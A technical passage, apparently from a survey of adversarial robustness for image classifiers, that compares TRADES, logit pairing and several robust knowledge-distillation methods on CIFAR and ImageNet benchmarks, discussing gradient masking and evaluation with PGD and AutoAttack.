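The label appears only in the first term, which is computed on the clean image. The second term trains the network to reproduce its own clean output everywhere within the radius, and $\beta$, often 6, sets the balance between the two.

The maximum in the second term comes from an upper bound on the boundary error. In a two-class classifier where the sign of a single score $f(x)$ determines the class, perturbing $x$ to $x'$ changes the prediction when $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. If $\phi$ is a decreasing loss that is at least 1 at zero, then for any positive constant $\lambda$, $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is at least 1 wherever the prediction changes. Its maximum over the allowed region, averaged over all inputs, is therefore at least as large as the boundary error, and training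 can reduce the error by reducing this bound.

The bound on the boundary error requires the maximum of the penalty itself. Adversarial logit pairing instead finds a point by attacking the label and measures the logit distance there. That distance might be small even if the output changes a lot elsewhere in the region, so a low pairing loss doesn't guarantee a low boundary error. TRADES doesn't give a guarantee in practice either, because PGD only approximates the maximum and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the extension from two classes to many is a heuristic. But the TRADES attack is at least designed to maximize the penalty.

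A gradient-based attack on the divergence cannot start from the clean image. At $x'=x$ the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. TRADES therefore adds a little Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, to the clean image before starting the attack.

When a network is confident and correct, attacking the divergence is almost the same as attacking the label. The part of the divergence that depends on $x'$ is $-\sum_i p_i(x)\log p_i(x')$. If the clean output is 95% cat, the cat term gets 95% of the weight in this sum, and an untargeted attack on the label also tries to lower the probability of cat. The two attacks differ more when the clean output is uncertain or wrong. The biggest difference is between these two attacks and the one Kannan and colleagues used on ImageNet, which pushed each image toward one of the 999 wrong classes.

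### How TRADES has fared

On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.031 and with $\beta=6$, the wide residual network of Zhang and colleagues kept 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000, so it passed the test that the logit-pairing network had failed. The expected trade-off also appeared in a smaller network, where raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%.

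AutoAttack reduced the wide network's accuracy to 53.08%, so the original paper modestly overestimated its robustness. Of the four attacks in Croce and Hein's results, the gradient-free Square Attack was the weakest, leaving accuracy at 59.43%, as expected when a network's gradients are useful. On MNIST, AutoAttack lowered the reported 95.60% to 92.83%. Here Square Attack was the strongest of the four, which hints at slight gradient masking, but the gap to the next attack was only 0.6 points.

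Not every network trained with TRADES is this well behaved. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with $\beta=3$ and identical settings apart from the random seed. These are the accuracies of two of them, in per cent:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
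| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network does better on clean images and under PGD, yet it has about half the robustness of the regular one. Anyone who used PGD to choose between the two would pick the less robust network. Researchers commonly use PGD to decide which checkpoint to keep from a training run, so they could make the same mistake there.

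The problem depends strongly on the settings. Li and colleagues counted a network as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With $\beta=1$, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size they tried. With $\beta=3$, all ten were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With $\beta=6$ and a batch size of 128, the values Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, one run in ten was unstable. A lower learning rate also helped, and the problem was less common on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

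During the unstable phase of one run, the network became more accurate on perturbed training images than on clean ones, which suggests that it had adapted to the training attack. At the same time, the gradient of the divergence term spiked, while the gradient of the label term stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues concluded that the network overfits to the training attack by making the loss surface too rugged for gradient-based attacks to climb, and noted the similarity to logit pairing. Some runs recovered by themselves. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring how well the attack converges and adding noise to the inputs when it stops converging.

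Their explanation fits these observations, but it leaves the effect of $\beta$ somewhat puzzling. In their experiments, masking became much rarer when the term that matches the clean and perturbed outputs had a heavier weight. If that matching causes the masking, one might expect a heavier weight to make masking worse.

### Why the two losses had different fates

A popular explanation is that TRADES chooses its training attacks to maximize its own penalty, while adversarial logit pairing doesn't. The theory supports this, but no experiment described here changed only the training attack. The main comparison in Zhang and colleagues' paper leaves out adversarial logit pairing. The two methods' best-known results also come from very different tests. Logit pairing was tested with 1,000 classes and a radius of 16/255, and TRADES with ten classes and about half that radius.

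Al-Najjar and colleagues come closest to separating the possible causes. Their loss includes a form of logit pairing, but their training attack maximises the paired distance itself. Their student was about as robust as TRADES under AutoAttack, so matching logits rather than probabilities is not enough to make such a defence fail. But their frozen reference network might have stabilised the training, so the result doesn't prove that the choice of attack made the difference. Mosbach and colleagues also found that logit pairing kept some robustness on CIFAR-10 even when the training attack didn't maximise the paired distance.

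The difference in evaluation is better established. Kannan and colleagues had tried virtual adversarial training, which is very close to the second term of TRADES. This method, designed for learning from unlabelled images, finds perturbations that maximise the KL divergence between clean and perturbed outputs, then trains the network to reduce it. On MNIST it improved on ordinary adversarial training, but logit pairing consistently scored higher, so they developed logit pairing instead. Their MNIST test used 40 steps of PGD. In the same setting, Mosbach and colleagues later found that logit squeezing scored 70.6%, which fell to 5.0% with restarts. A comparison under such a weak attack can favour the method that masks its gradients more, so it may have led Kannan and colleagues to discard the better idea.

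## Distilling from a robustly trained teacher

The frozen references so far have been ordinary networks, which an attacker can fool on almost every image. An adversarially trained teacher might pass on some of its robustness. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues tested this in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) by distilling on clean images, as in defensive distillation, and changing only the teacher.

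### Robust teachers and clean images

In their main experiments, Goldblum and colleagues trained two students on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network with about 11 million parameters) and MobileNetV2 (a network for mobile devices with 2.3 million). Each student matched its teacher's probabilities on clean images at $T=30$, with no loss term for the label. They tested robustness with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255.

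Both students of an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy under this attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 44.46%, and its students had 40.13% (ResNet-18) and 38.21% (MobileNetV2). Both teachers' students were trained with the same loss and images, so the difference comes from the teacher. Distillation on clean images is also faster than adversarial training, taking about 5 hours for a MobileNetV2 compared with 41.

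The high temperature does not explain the result. The MobileNetV2 student still had 35.44% robust accuracy at $T=1$, and it stayed near 38.5% between $T=10$ and $T=100$. Distilling at $T=30$ and deploying at $T=1$ also shouldn't inflate the logits here. The robust teacher was trained at $T=1$, and distillation divides both networks' logits by 30, so the student matches the teacher best when its logits equal the teacher's.

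The transfer of robustness is fragile, however. Giving the true label 1% of the weight in the loss reduced the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under attack from 38.21% to 28.36%, and a 5% weight reduced it to 9.65%. Some robust teachers also produced students with very little robustness. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, had 45.75% accuracy under attack, but its MobileNetV2 student had only 5.46%. A TRADES-trained teacher of the same size had 56.61%, and its student had 21.69%. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.36% produced a student with 1.30%.

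The student with 5.46% robust accuracy had 92.49% clean accuracy, eight points higher than its teacher's. It evidently hadn't learned to copy the teacher on new images, possibly because the large teacher had fitted its training images so closely that its outputs on them were hardly more informative than labels. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would be consistent with the harm done by adding labels to the loss.

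### Adversarially Robust Distillation

To make the transfer more reliable, Goldblum and colleagues also attacked the student's training images. Write $p$ for the student's probabilities, $q$ for the teacher's and $D$ for the KL divergence between them. The loss of Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) is

$$\alpha T^2\, D\big(p^{(T)}(x'),\, q^{(T)}(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, H\big(y,\, p^{(T)}(x)\big).$$

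Ten steps of PGD against the student produce the attacked image $x'$ by maximising the student's cross-entropy with the true label. The teacher processes only the clean image, so one can compute its outputs in advance. In most of the experiments $\alpha$ is 1, which removes the second term, so only the attack uses the label.

The original experiments include all four combinations of ordinary or robust teacher and clean or attacked images. These are the accuracies of the MobileNetV2 student in per cent, with a ResNet-18 as the teacher:

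| Teacher | Student's training images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Adversarially trained | Clean | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 84.18 | 44.61 |
| Adversarially trained | Attacked | 79.47 | 50.22 |
| None, true labels | Attacked | 80.50 | 46.90 |

Most of the robustness in ARD comes from training the student on attacked images. With that training in place, replacing an ordinary teacher with a robust one adds 5.6 points of robust accuracy, and replacing the true labels with the robust teacher's outputs adds 3.3. Compared with true labels, an ordinary teacher makes the student less robust but raises its clean accuracy by 3.7 points.

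ARD also worked with the TRADES-trained WideResNet as teacher, where clean-image distillation had failed. Its MobileNetV2 student reached 50.42% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and kept 49.98% when the PGD attack was extended to 1,000 steps, whereas adversarial logit pairing had collapsed under a longer attack. On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 student reached 27.64%, compared with 22.80% for adversarial training and 28.36% for its teacher.

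A ResNet-18 distilled from a robust ResNet-18 scored 51.21%, 6.75 points more than its teacher. The teacher was a poor baseline for measuring the gain from soft targets, because it was less robust than the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, which has a fifth as many parameters. In later experiments with a similar attack, a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training scored 49.11%. Against that baseline, the gain would be about two points.

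Goldblum and colleagues tried two further changes and rejected both. Using the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Generating attacks by maximising the KL divergence instead of the label loss lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Later methods adopted both changes and reported improvements.

### Changing the attack and the target

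Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the label from every part of the loss, including the attack. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,D\big(p(x),\,q(x)\big) + \alpha\, D\big(p(x'),\,q(x)\big),$$

and its attack looks for the $x'$ that maximises $D(p(x'),q(x))$. The temperature is 1 throughout. RSLAD resembles TRADES with the student's own clean output replaced by that of a robust teacher.

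Zi and colleagues tested how much the source of the targets matters by training a ResNet-18 with this loss on three kinds of soft label. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.49% with a robust teacher's outputs, 47.88% with label smoothing and 42.87% with an ordinary teacher's outputs. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 45.83% with plain labels, so an ordinary teacher was worse than no teacher. Al-Najjar and colleagues did much better with a frozen ordinary reference, at 50.56%, but their loss also pulled the student's outputs on clean and attacked inputs together.

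Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, found that a robust teacher becomes less accurate on the student's attacked images as training proceeds. The likely reason is that a more robust student leads the attack to harder images, which were not part of the teacher's own training. Their method, introspective adversarial distillation, therefore relies on the teacher to different degrees:

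- If the teacher classifies both the clean and the attacked image correctly, the student follows the teacher.
- If the teacher is right only on the clean image, the student partly follows its own clean output.
- If the teacher is wrong on both, the student follows only its own clean output.

In practice, a continuous weight replaces these categories. It is $w = q_y(x')^\beta$, the probability that the teacher gives the right class on the attacked image, raised to a chosen power. Zi and colleagues write the loss as

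$$w\,D\big(p(x'),\,q(x)\big) + (1-w)\,D\big(p(x'),\,p(x)\big).$$

The version that Zhu and colleagues built on ARD instead keeps the teacher's term at full strength and adds the student's term, so it doesn't reduce reliance on the teacher's targets where the teacher fails.

Teacher unreliability is also a weaker reason for weighting in ARD than in methods that use $q(x')$ as the target. ARD takes its target from the clean image, so a teacher that fails on $x'$ doesn't corrupt the target. The weight might still help by identifying difficult images.

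One such method is adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), which Huang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*. Its attack looks for the point where student and teacher disagree most, and training then reduces the disagreement there:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x'),\,q(x')\big).$$

The full loss can include a clean-image term, but the main experiments omit it. AdaAD needs more computation than RSLAD because each attack step computes gradients through the teacher as well as the student.

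Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed target makes the student too smooth. ARD and RSLAD train the student to give the same output vector everywhere within the radius, but even a robust teacher's output changes a little from point to point. AdaAD trains the student's output to change only as the teacher's does. If the student's output is within distance $r$ of the teacher's at every point in the region, then the student's output changes between any two points by at most the teacher's change plus $2r$.

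AdaAD therefore depends on the teacher's smoothness, while ARD does not, because it shows the teacher only clean images. A student that perfectly matched an ordinary teacher under AdaAD would be fooled by all of that teacher's adversarial examples.

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, also use the teacher's output on the attacked image, but mix it with the true label. Their Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD) minimises $H(\alpha q(x') + (1-\alpha)y,\; p(x'))$. The methods compare as follows:

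| Training | The attack maximises | Teacher's input | Target on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | $H(y,p(x'))$ | no teacher | $y$ |
| TRADES | $D(p(x'),p(x))$ | no teacher | $p(x)$ |
| ARD | $H(y,p(x'))$ | clean | $q(x)$ |
| Introspective distillation | $H(y,p(x'))$ | clean for the target, attacked for the weight | $w\,q(x)+(1-w)\,p(x)$ |
| RSLAD | $D(p(x'),q(x))$ | clean | $q(x)$ |
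| AKD | $H(y,p(x'))$ | attacked | $\alpha\, q(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y$ |
| AdaAD | $D(p(x'),q(x'))$ | attacked | $q(x')$ |

### One image through the losses

Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat produces the following outputs. Each cell gives invented probabilities for cat, dog and truck.

| Network | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 |
| Teacher | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 |

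The student now predicts dog, while the teacher still predicts cat but with less confidence. The example uses a temperature of 1, $\beta=1$ for introspective distillation, which gives $w=0.5$, and $\alpha=0.8$ for AKD. The loss below is the KL divergence from the target to the student's output on the attacked image. The target comes first, as in the loss of Hinton and colleagues, whereas the ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD papers write the student's output first. This difference changes the loss values but not their ranking. The last column gives the target probability of cat minus the student's 0.40, which is how strongly each loss raises the student's cat logit.

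| Training | Target: cat, dog, truck | Loss | Push on the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1, 0, 0 | 0.916 | 0.60 |
| TRADES | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.254 | 0.35 |
| Introspective distillation | 0.725, 0.225, 0.05 | 0.219 | 0.325 |
| ARD and RSLAD | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.184 | 0.30 |
| AKD | 0.60, 0.336, 0.064 | 0.081 | 0.20 |
| AdaAD | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.10 |

Every loss pushes the student back toward cat, but by very different amounts. Ordinary adversarial training uses a target of 100% cat, even though a robust network has low confidence on this image. AdaAD pushes the student only slightly, because the teacher's confidence is also low. RSLAD also has a term for the clean image, but it is only 0.007 here before weighting, since the student and teacher almost agree on that image.

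The table uses the same attacked image for every method, but in training each attack would produce its own. An attack on the label tends to produce images like this one, where the student gives cat a low probability. The AdaAD attack would probably produce a different image, on which the teacher is still confident and the student is not.

Using $q(x')$ also carries the risk that the teacher misclassifies the attacked image. If the teacher in the example gave that image 0.40 for cat and 0.52 for dog, AdaAD would teach the student the wrong class. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested AdaIAD, which combines AdaAD with introspective distillation and relies less on the teacher where it fails.

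### PGD and AutoAttack on the same student

Zi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several of these methods. Zi and colleagues used a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, which has 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, and tested with 20-step PGD. For the results in the table, Huang and colleagues used a larger teacher, a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and tested with 10-step PGD. The radius is 8/255, and all figures are percentages.

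| Training | PGD (34-10 teacher) | AutoAttack (34-10 teacher) | PGD (34-20 teacher) | AutoAttack (34-20 teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 51.11 | 45.83 | 52.87 | 47.69 |
| TRADES, no teacher | 53.68 | 49.23 | 53.18 | 49.21 |
| ARD | 54.20 | 49.19 | 53.11 | 48.07 |
| Introspective distillation | 54.18 | 49.10 | 54.92 | 49.85 |
| RSLAD | 55.94 | 51.49 | 53.46 | 48.66 |
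| AdaAD | – | – | 56.40 | 51.37 |
| AdaIAD | – | – | 58.34 | 52.96 |

AutoAttack lowers accuracy by another 4 to 5.4 points for every method. The drop is about as large for the distilled students as for networks trained without a teacher, so distillation doesn't seem to add much gradient masking. This is supported by the gradient-free Square Attack, which lowered the accuracy of Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student less than PGD did, to 57.90%.

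Still, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack results is large enough to reverse small differences between methods. In the experiments of Zi and colleagues, ARD leads TRADES by half a point under PGD and trails it very slightly under AutoAttack. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer reversal with another teacher. Its ARD student beat plain adversarial training under PGD, 50.71% to 49.68%, but lost under AutoAttack, 45.78% to 46.63%.

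The reported RSLAD results differ by more than the choice of attack can explain. RSLAD beats TRADES by 2.3 points under AutoAttack in its original paper but loses by half a point in the comparison by Huang and colleagues. The original experiments used 300 epochs (passes through the training images), while the later ones used 200, had a different teacher and dropped the clean-image term. A new method can therefore appear to beat RSLAD by several points partly because the RSLAD baseline is weak.

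Longer training explains only part of the original gain. When Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 epochs too, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.19% to 49.70%. Switching only to the RSLAD attack gave 50.35%, and switching only to the RSLAD training loss gave 49.94%. Both changes together gave 51.49%, so they seem to work better in combination. The gain from switching the attack also conflicts with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that attacking the KL divergence did not help, though their experiments used a much higher temperature in the loss.

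RSLAD also reduced robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training while robust training accuracy still rises. Plain adversarial training lost 2.2 points of accuracy under AutoAttack between its best and last checkpoints, while RSLAD lost 0.2. TRADES lost none, so a separate teacher is not necessary for this benefit.

### The 54.23% result

AdaAD's best-known result is 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with a search radius of 32/255, four times the radius used in the test. At the normal training radius, the same student and teacher gave 51.37%.

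Training with a larger radius usually lowers both clean accuracy and robustness sharply. At 32/255, the other methods that Huang and colleagues tested fell below 60% clean accuracy and below 40% under AutoAttack. With a fixed target, the student must keep the output for the original image, but an attack at this radius can change the image so much that doing so is very hard, or not even sensible. AdaAD lets the target change with the image, and its clean accuracy stayed almost constant. Its robustness improved, which may be because the larger radius lets the student match the teacher over a larger region.

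With a less robust WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, the larger radius raised AdaAD from 50.06% to 52.86%, slightly above the teacher's 51.79%, so the gain is less likely to depend on one particular teacher. But the comparison with other methods somewhat favors AdaAD, because Huang and colleagues report its best result over several training radii, and the method is designed to benefit from this choice. A fairer comparison is with the best ResNet-18 trained without additional data on RobustBench at the time, which had 52.48%. AdaAD improves on that by 1.75 points.

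### Mixed labels and early-stopped teachers

Distillation might also improve a network that is already large. Maroto and colleagues tested this with AKD, using teachers and students of the same architecture so that no gain could come from a bigger teacher.

AKD was combined with a strong form of adversarial training that uses generated images, augmentation and weight averaging. A WideResNet-28 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 87.78% clean accuracy and 58.18% accuracy under AutoAttack. An identical network trained with it as the teacher, with no true labels in the target, reached 88.09% and 60.55%. Giving the true labels 20% of the weight in the target raised these figures to 88.40% and 61.23%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD rose by only 1.6 points, from 61.60% to 63.19%, so the gain was larger under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. This pattern is unusual for a defence that relies on gradient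 masking, which makes the improvement more credible.

The labels presumably correct some of the teacher's errors on attacked images. They matter more when the teacher is an ordinary network, because its outputs on such images are often wrong. In the experiments with ResNet-18, an ordinary teacher raised clean accuracy from 84.22% to 86.28% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 44.63%. A robust teacher lowered clean accuracy to 82.70% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.66%. The labels are therefore useful here, where the student has to predict them on attacked images, even though they did so much harm in clean-image distillation.

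Maroto and colleagues also found that a ResNet-18 teacher works best if its training stops early. They trained robust teachers for up to 50 epochs and used one stopped at epoch 30 in their tests of label mixing. Stopping early made the student more robust but lowered its clean accuracy. They suggest that with longer training the teacher starts to memorise its training images and becomes too confident, so its outputs carry less information about similar classes.

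However, stopping the teacher's training early does not always help. For the WideResNet-28, stopping the teacher at epoch 100 lowered the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.55% to 59.97%. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to the augmentation, which delays memorisation. Averaging four robust ResNet-18 teachers raised the student's accuracy only slightly, from 47.66% to 47.96%.

They also suggest that mixed targets may reduce the student's Lipschitz constant by discouraging overconfidence, but they report no measurements of that constant, and less confident targets also reduce the class margin.

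### Low-temperature distillation

Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, return to an ordinary teacher, but use its soft labels in a way that avoids the inflated logits of defensive distillation. Their loss is TRADES with the true label replaced by the teacher's output at a temperature $\tau$:

$$H\big(q^{(\tau)}(x),\,p(x)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(p(x'),\,p(x)\big)$$

The teacher influences only the student's output on clean images. The second term of the loss is the TRADES penalty, with $\lambda$ around 6. The attack uses the true label.

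The temperature has to soften the teacher's output without erasing the differences between the wrong classes. Suppose the teacher gives the cat picture logits of 30, 15 and 0. At $\tau=1$, dog gets a probability of about 0.0000003, so the output is no more useful than a label. At $\tau=5$, the probabilities become 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. Chen and Lee say the best value depends on the dataset and the network. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are usually overconfident and need a higher temperature, while the outputs of an ImageNet network may already be soft enough. To choose a temperature, they first train trial networks on clean images alone, with soft labels at several temperatures.

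Defensive distillation trains the student at the teacher's high temperature, which inflates the student's logits. Low-temperature distillation uses $\tau$ to soften only the teacher's output and gives the student a separate, fixed temperature. With an ordinary softmax, the student can match the target probabilities 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 with logits like 6, 3 and 0 instead of 30, 15 and 0, so its gradients remain usable.

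The student's robustness has to come from the second term, since smaller logits alone don't provide it. The soft labels can at most help that term work better.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and Lee report 55.09% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-34-10 without additional data, compared with 53.08% for TRADES with the same architecture. Adding adversarial weight perturbation raised the best result to 58.19%, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the soft labels. They report 31.13% on CIFAR-100, close to the 31.20% of Cui and colleagues' learnable boundary with weight perturbation, which also learns from an ordinary network, and 42.08% on ImageNet, about 4 points above earlier results with the same architecture.

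The AdaAD student that scored 54.23% learned from a robust WideResNet-34-20, which had itself learned from an ordinary network through low-temperature distillation. Huang and colleagues list the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack as 57.71%, which is good evidence that low-temperature distillation avoids serious masking.

### The gain over training without a teacher

The benefit of a robust teacher depends mainly on whether it is larger than the student and on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. A teacher of the same size adds little to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues taught a ResNet-18 with another, adversarially trained ResNet-18 that had 47.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. The student reached 46.61% with ARD, 49.06% with RSLAD, 49.61% with AdaAD and 50.19% with AdaIAD. TRADES reached 49.21% without a teacher, about one point less than AdaIAD. The AKD student of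 Maroto and colleagues gained 0.7 points over adversarial training.

Larger robust teachers help more. At the normal training radius, AdaAD's advantage over TRADES is 0.9 points with one large teacher and 2.2 with the other, and AdaIAD's is 1.5 and 3.8. The original RSLAD result is 2.3 points. A realistic estimate of the gain for a small CIFAR-10 network is therefore one to four points under AutoAttack, or about five if one accepts AdaAD's larger training radius. Al-Najjar and colleagues gained only 0.3 points over TRADES with an ordinary reference network. But a more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student, as Goldblum and colleagues found when distilling on clean images, so these gains are not guaranteed.

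On CIFAR-100, distilled students scored about three points higher under AutoAttack than the best networks trained without a teacher. Huang and colleagues got 27.77% with RSLAD and 27.98% with AdaIAD, compared with 24.99% for a ResNet-18 trained adversarially without a teacher and stopped early. Maroto and colleagues reported a gain of almost five points for a ResNet-18, from 19.67% to 24.61%, but this can overstate the benefit of distillation because the early-stopped network scored slightly higher without a teacher.

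The three-point gain for the WideResNet-28 is the strongest evidence that distillation can improve a well-tuned network, since its teacher had the same architecture and used the same training techniques. But training a teacher and then a student takes at least twice as many training runs, and the baselines in these comparisons don't get the extra computation spent on the teacher. Longer training or averaging several networks might produce some of the same gain.

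Progress on small students has slowed since 2021. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 to match a robust teacher's internal features as well as its outputs. The student reached 83.25% clean accuracy and 51.81% under AutoAttack, barely above the original RSLAD result. Adding an ordinary teacher for the clean images raised clean accuracy to about 84% but left accuracy under AutoAttack between 51.69% and 51.89%. Student size had a larger effect, with accuracy under AutoAttack rising from 44.29% at 1 million parameters to 53.52% at 21 million when a single robust teacher was used.

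## Matching the teacher's input gradients

The distillation losses so far compare the student and the teacher at particular inputs, such as a clean image and one attacked copy. Agreement at an input does not fix how the two functions change around it. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the logits are approximately

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the logits. If student $S$ and teacher $T$ have the same logits at $x$, then nearby

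$$z_S(x+\delta) - z_T(x+\delta) \approx \big(J_S(x) - J_T(x)\big)\,\delta.$$

Suppose both networks give the cat picture a margin of 3 logits, but the margin can fall by 60 logits per unit of pixel change in the teacher and by 120 in the student. At a radius of 8/255, the teacher's margin can drop to 1.1 and the student's to −0.8, which is a misclassification. The distillation loss on the clean image is still zero. If the student also has to match the teacher's input gradients, its margin can fall only as fast as the teacher's, at least to first order.

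### Penalising gradients without a teacher

The simplest way to control gradients is to make them small. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this as a defence, using a loss that dates from 1992:

$$H(y,p(x)) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x H(y,p(x))\big\|_2^2$$

Training on this loss needs second derivatives, because the optimiser has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the network's weights. Its inventors therefore called the method double backpropagation.

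Ross and Doshi-Velez used defensive distillation at $T=50$ as a baseline, and it failed against transferred examples and targeted FGSM, as in other studies. They also found that the log-probabilities of the classes the network did not predict had gradients many orders of magnitude larger in distilled networks than in any other network, so distilled networks were very steep even where the loss gradient was zero.

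Their evidence for the gradient penalty itself is weak. They measured accuracy only under single-step attacks, and the penalised networks seemed vulnerable when the attacker had access to them. In a later comparison under ten steps of PGD, a CIFAR-10 network with a gradient penalty kept 21.32% accuracy, compared with 43.51% for an adversarially trained one.

Two later papers report more favourable results. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the penalty from differences between nearby outputs, which avoids computing second derivatives, and claims results competitive with adversarial training and no gradient masking. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for adversarial training with three PGD steps, using 60% of the computation. It finds that the penalty's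 effectiveness depends on smooth activation functions, which modern vision transformers use instead of the older piecewise-linear ones. This is probably because the gradient of a piecewise-linear network changes abruptly between linear pieces, so a small gradient at the image is weak evidence of a small gradient a short distance away.

### Copying the teacher's gradient

A penalty pulls every gradient towards zero, whereas a robust teacher can supply a different target for each image. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019) had already trained students to produce input gradients that resemble a teacher's. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, simply added the distance between the two gradients to the usual distillation loss:

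$$\lambda_1 H(y,p(x)) + \lambda_2 T^2 D\big(p^{(T)}(x),q^{(T)}(x)\big) + \lambda_3 \big\|\nabla_x H(y,p(x)) - \nabla_x H(y,q(x))\big\|_2$$

As before, $p$ is the student's output and $q$ the teacher's. The basic method uses only clean images.

Shao and colleagues prove that the student is at least as robust as the teacher under two conditions. The student must be perfect, meaning its loss is zero on every input, and both networks must be linear throughout the region where the teacher is robust. The proof uses the fact that two linear functions are identical if they have the same value and gradient at one point.

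The idea is right, but the proof has two gaps. First, zero loss requires the student to give the correct class a probability of exactly 1. Both loss gradients are then zero however the logits vary nearby, and the proof has to exclude this case. Second, the gradient of the cross-entropy is only one weighted combination of the logits' gradients. In the cat picture, dog is about 20 times as probable as truck, so an error in the dog logit's gradient can cancel an error 20 times as large in the truck logit's. This can't happen with two classes, because the combination determines the gradient of the margin. With more classes, the student would have to match the gradient of every logit, or at least of every difference between logits.

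A second result does not assume linearity. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap, within the radius $\varepsilon$, between a network's loss and the straight-line approximation to it at $x$. Then student and teacher losses on any perturbed image differ by at most

$$\gamma_S + \gamma_T + H(y,p(x)) + H(y,q(x)) + \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x H(y,p(x)) - \nabla_x H(y,q(x))\big\|.$$

A student with a perfectly matched gradient can therefore still be fragile if its loss curves sharply. Shao and colleagues measured $\gamma_S$ and the gradient distance on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The students are MobileNetV2 networks, the teacher is a TRADES-trained wide residual network, and the attack is 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

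| Student's training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Linearity gap, $\gamma_S$ | Gradient distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no teacher | 91.82 | 0.00 | 21.69 | 4.10 |
| Distillation on clean images | 92.56 | 5.97 | 10.29 | 1.96 |
| The same with gradient matching | 93.03 | 17.81 | 4.91 | 0.59 |
| ARD | 91.65 | 20.73 | 3.03 | 0.57 |
| ARD, gradient matching on clean images | 92.22 | 25.85 | 2.42 | 0.34 |
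| ARD, gradient matching on attacked images | 90.67 | 27.50 | 2.44 | 0.38 |

Adding gradient matching to clean-image distillation triples its robust accuracy without any attack during training. ARD's loss has no gradient-matching term, yet ARD brings the student's gradients about as close to the teacher's (0.57, compared with 0.59 for gradient matching), so training on attacked images evidently has much the same effect.

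All the robust accuracies are low, however. Goldblum and colleagues got 50.42% from ARD with the same kinds of student and teacher. Shao and colleagues measured their gains against a weak baseline, because they gave the true label half the weight in every experiment and acknowledge that ARD is more robust without the label.

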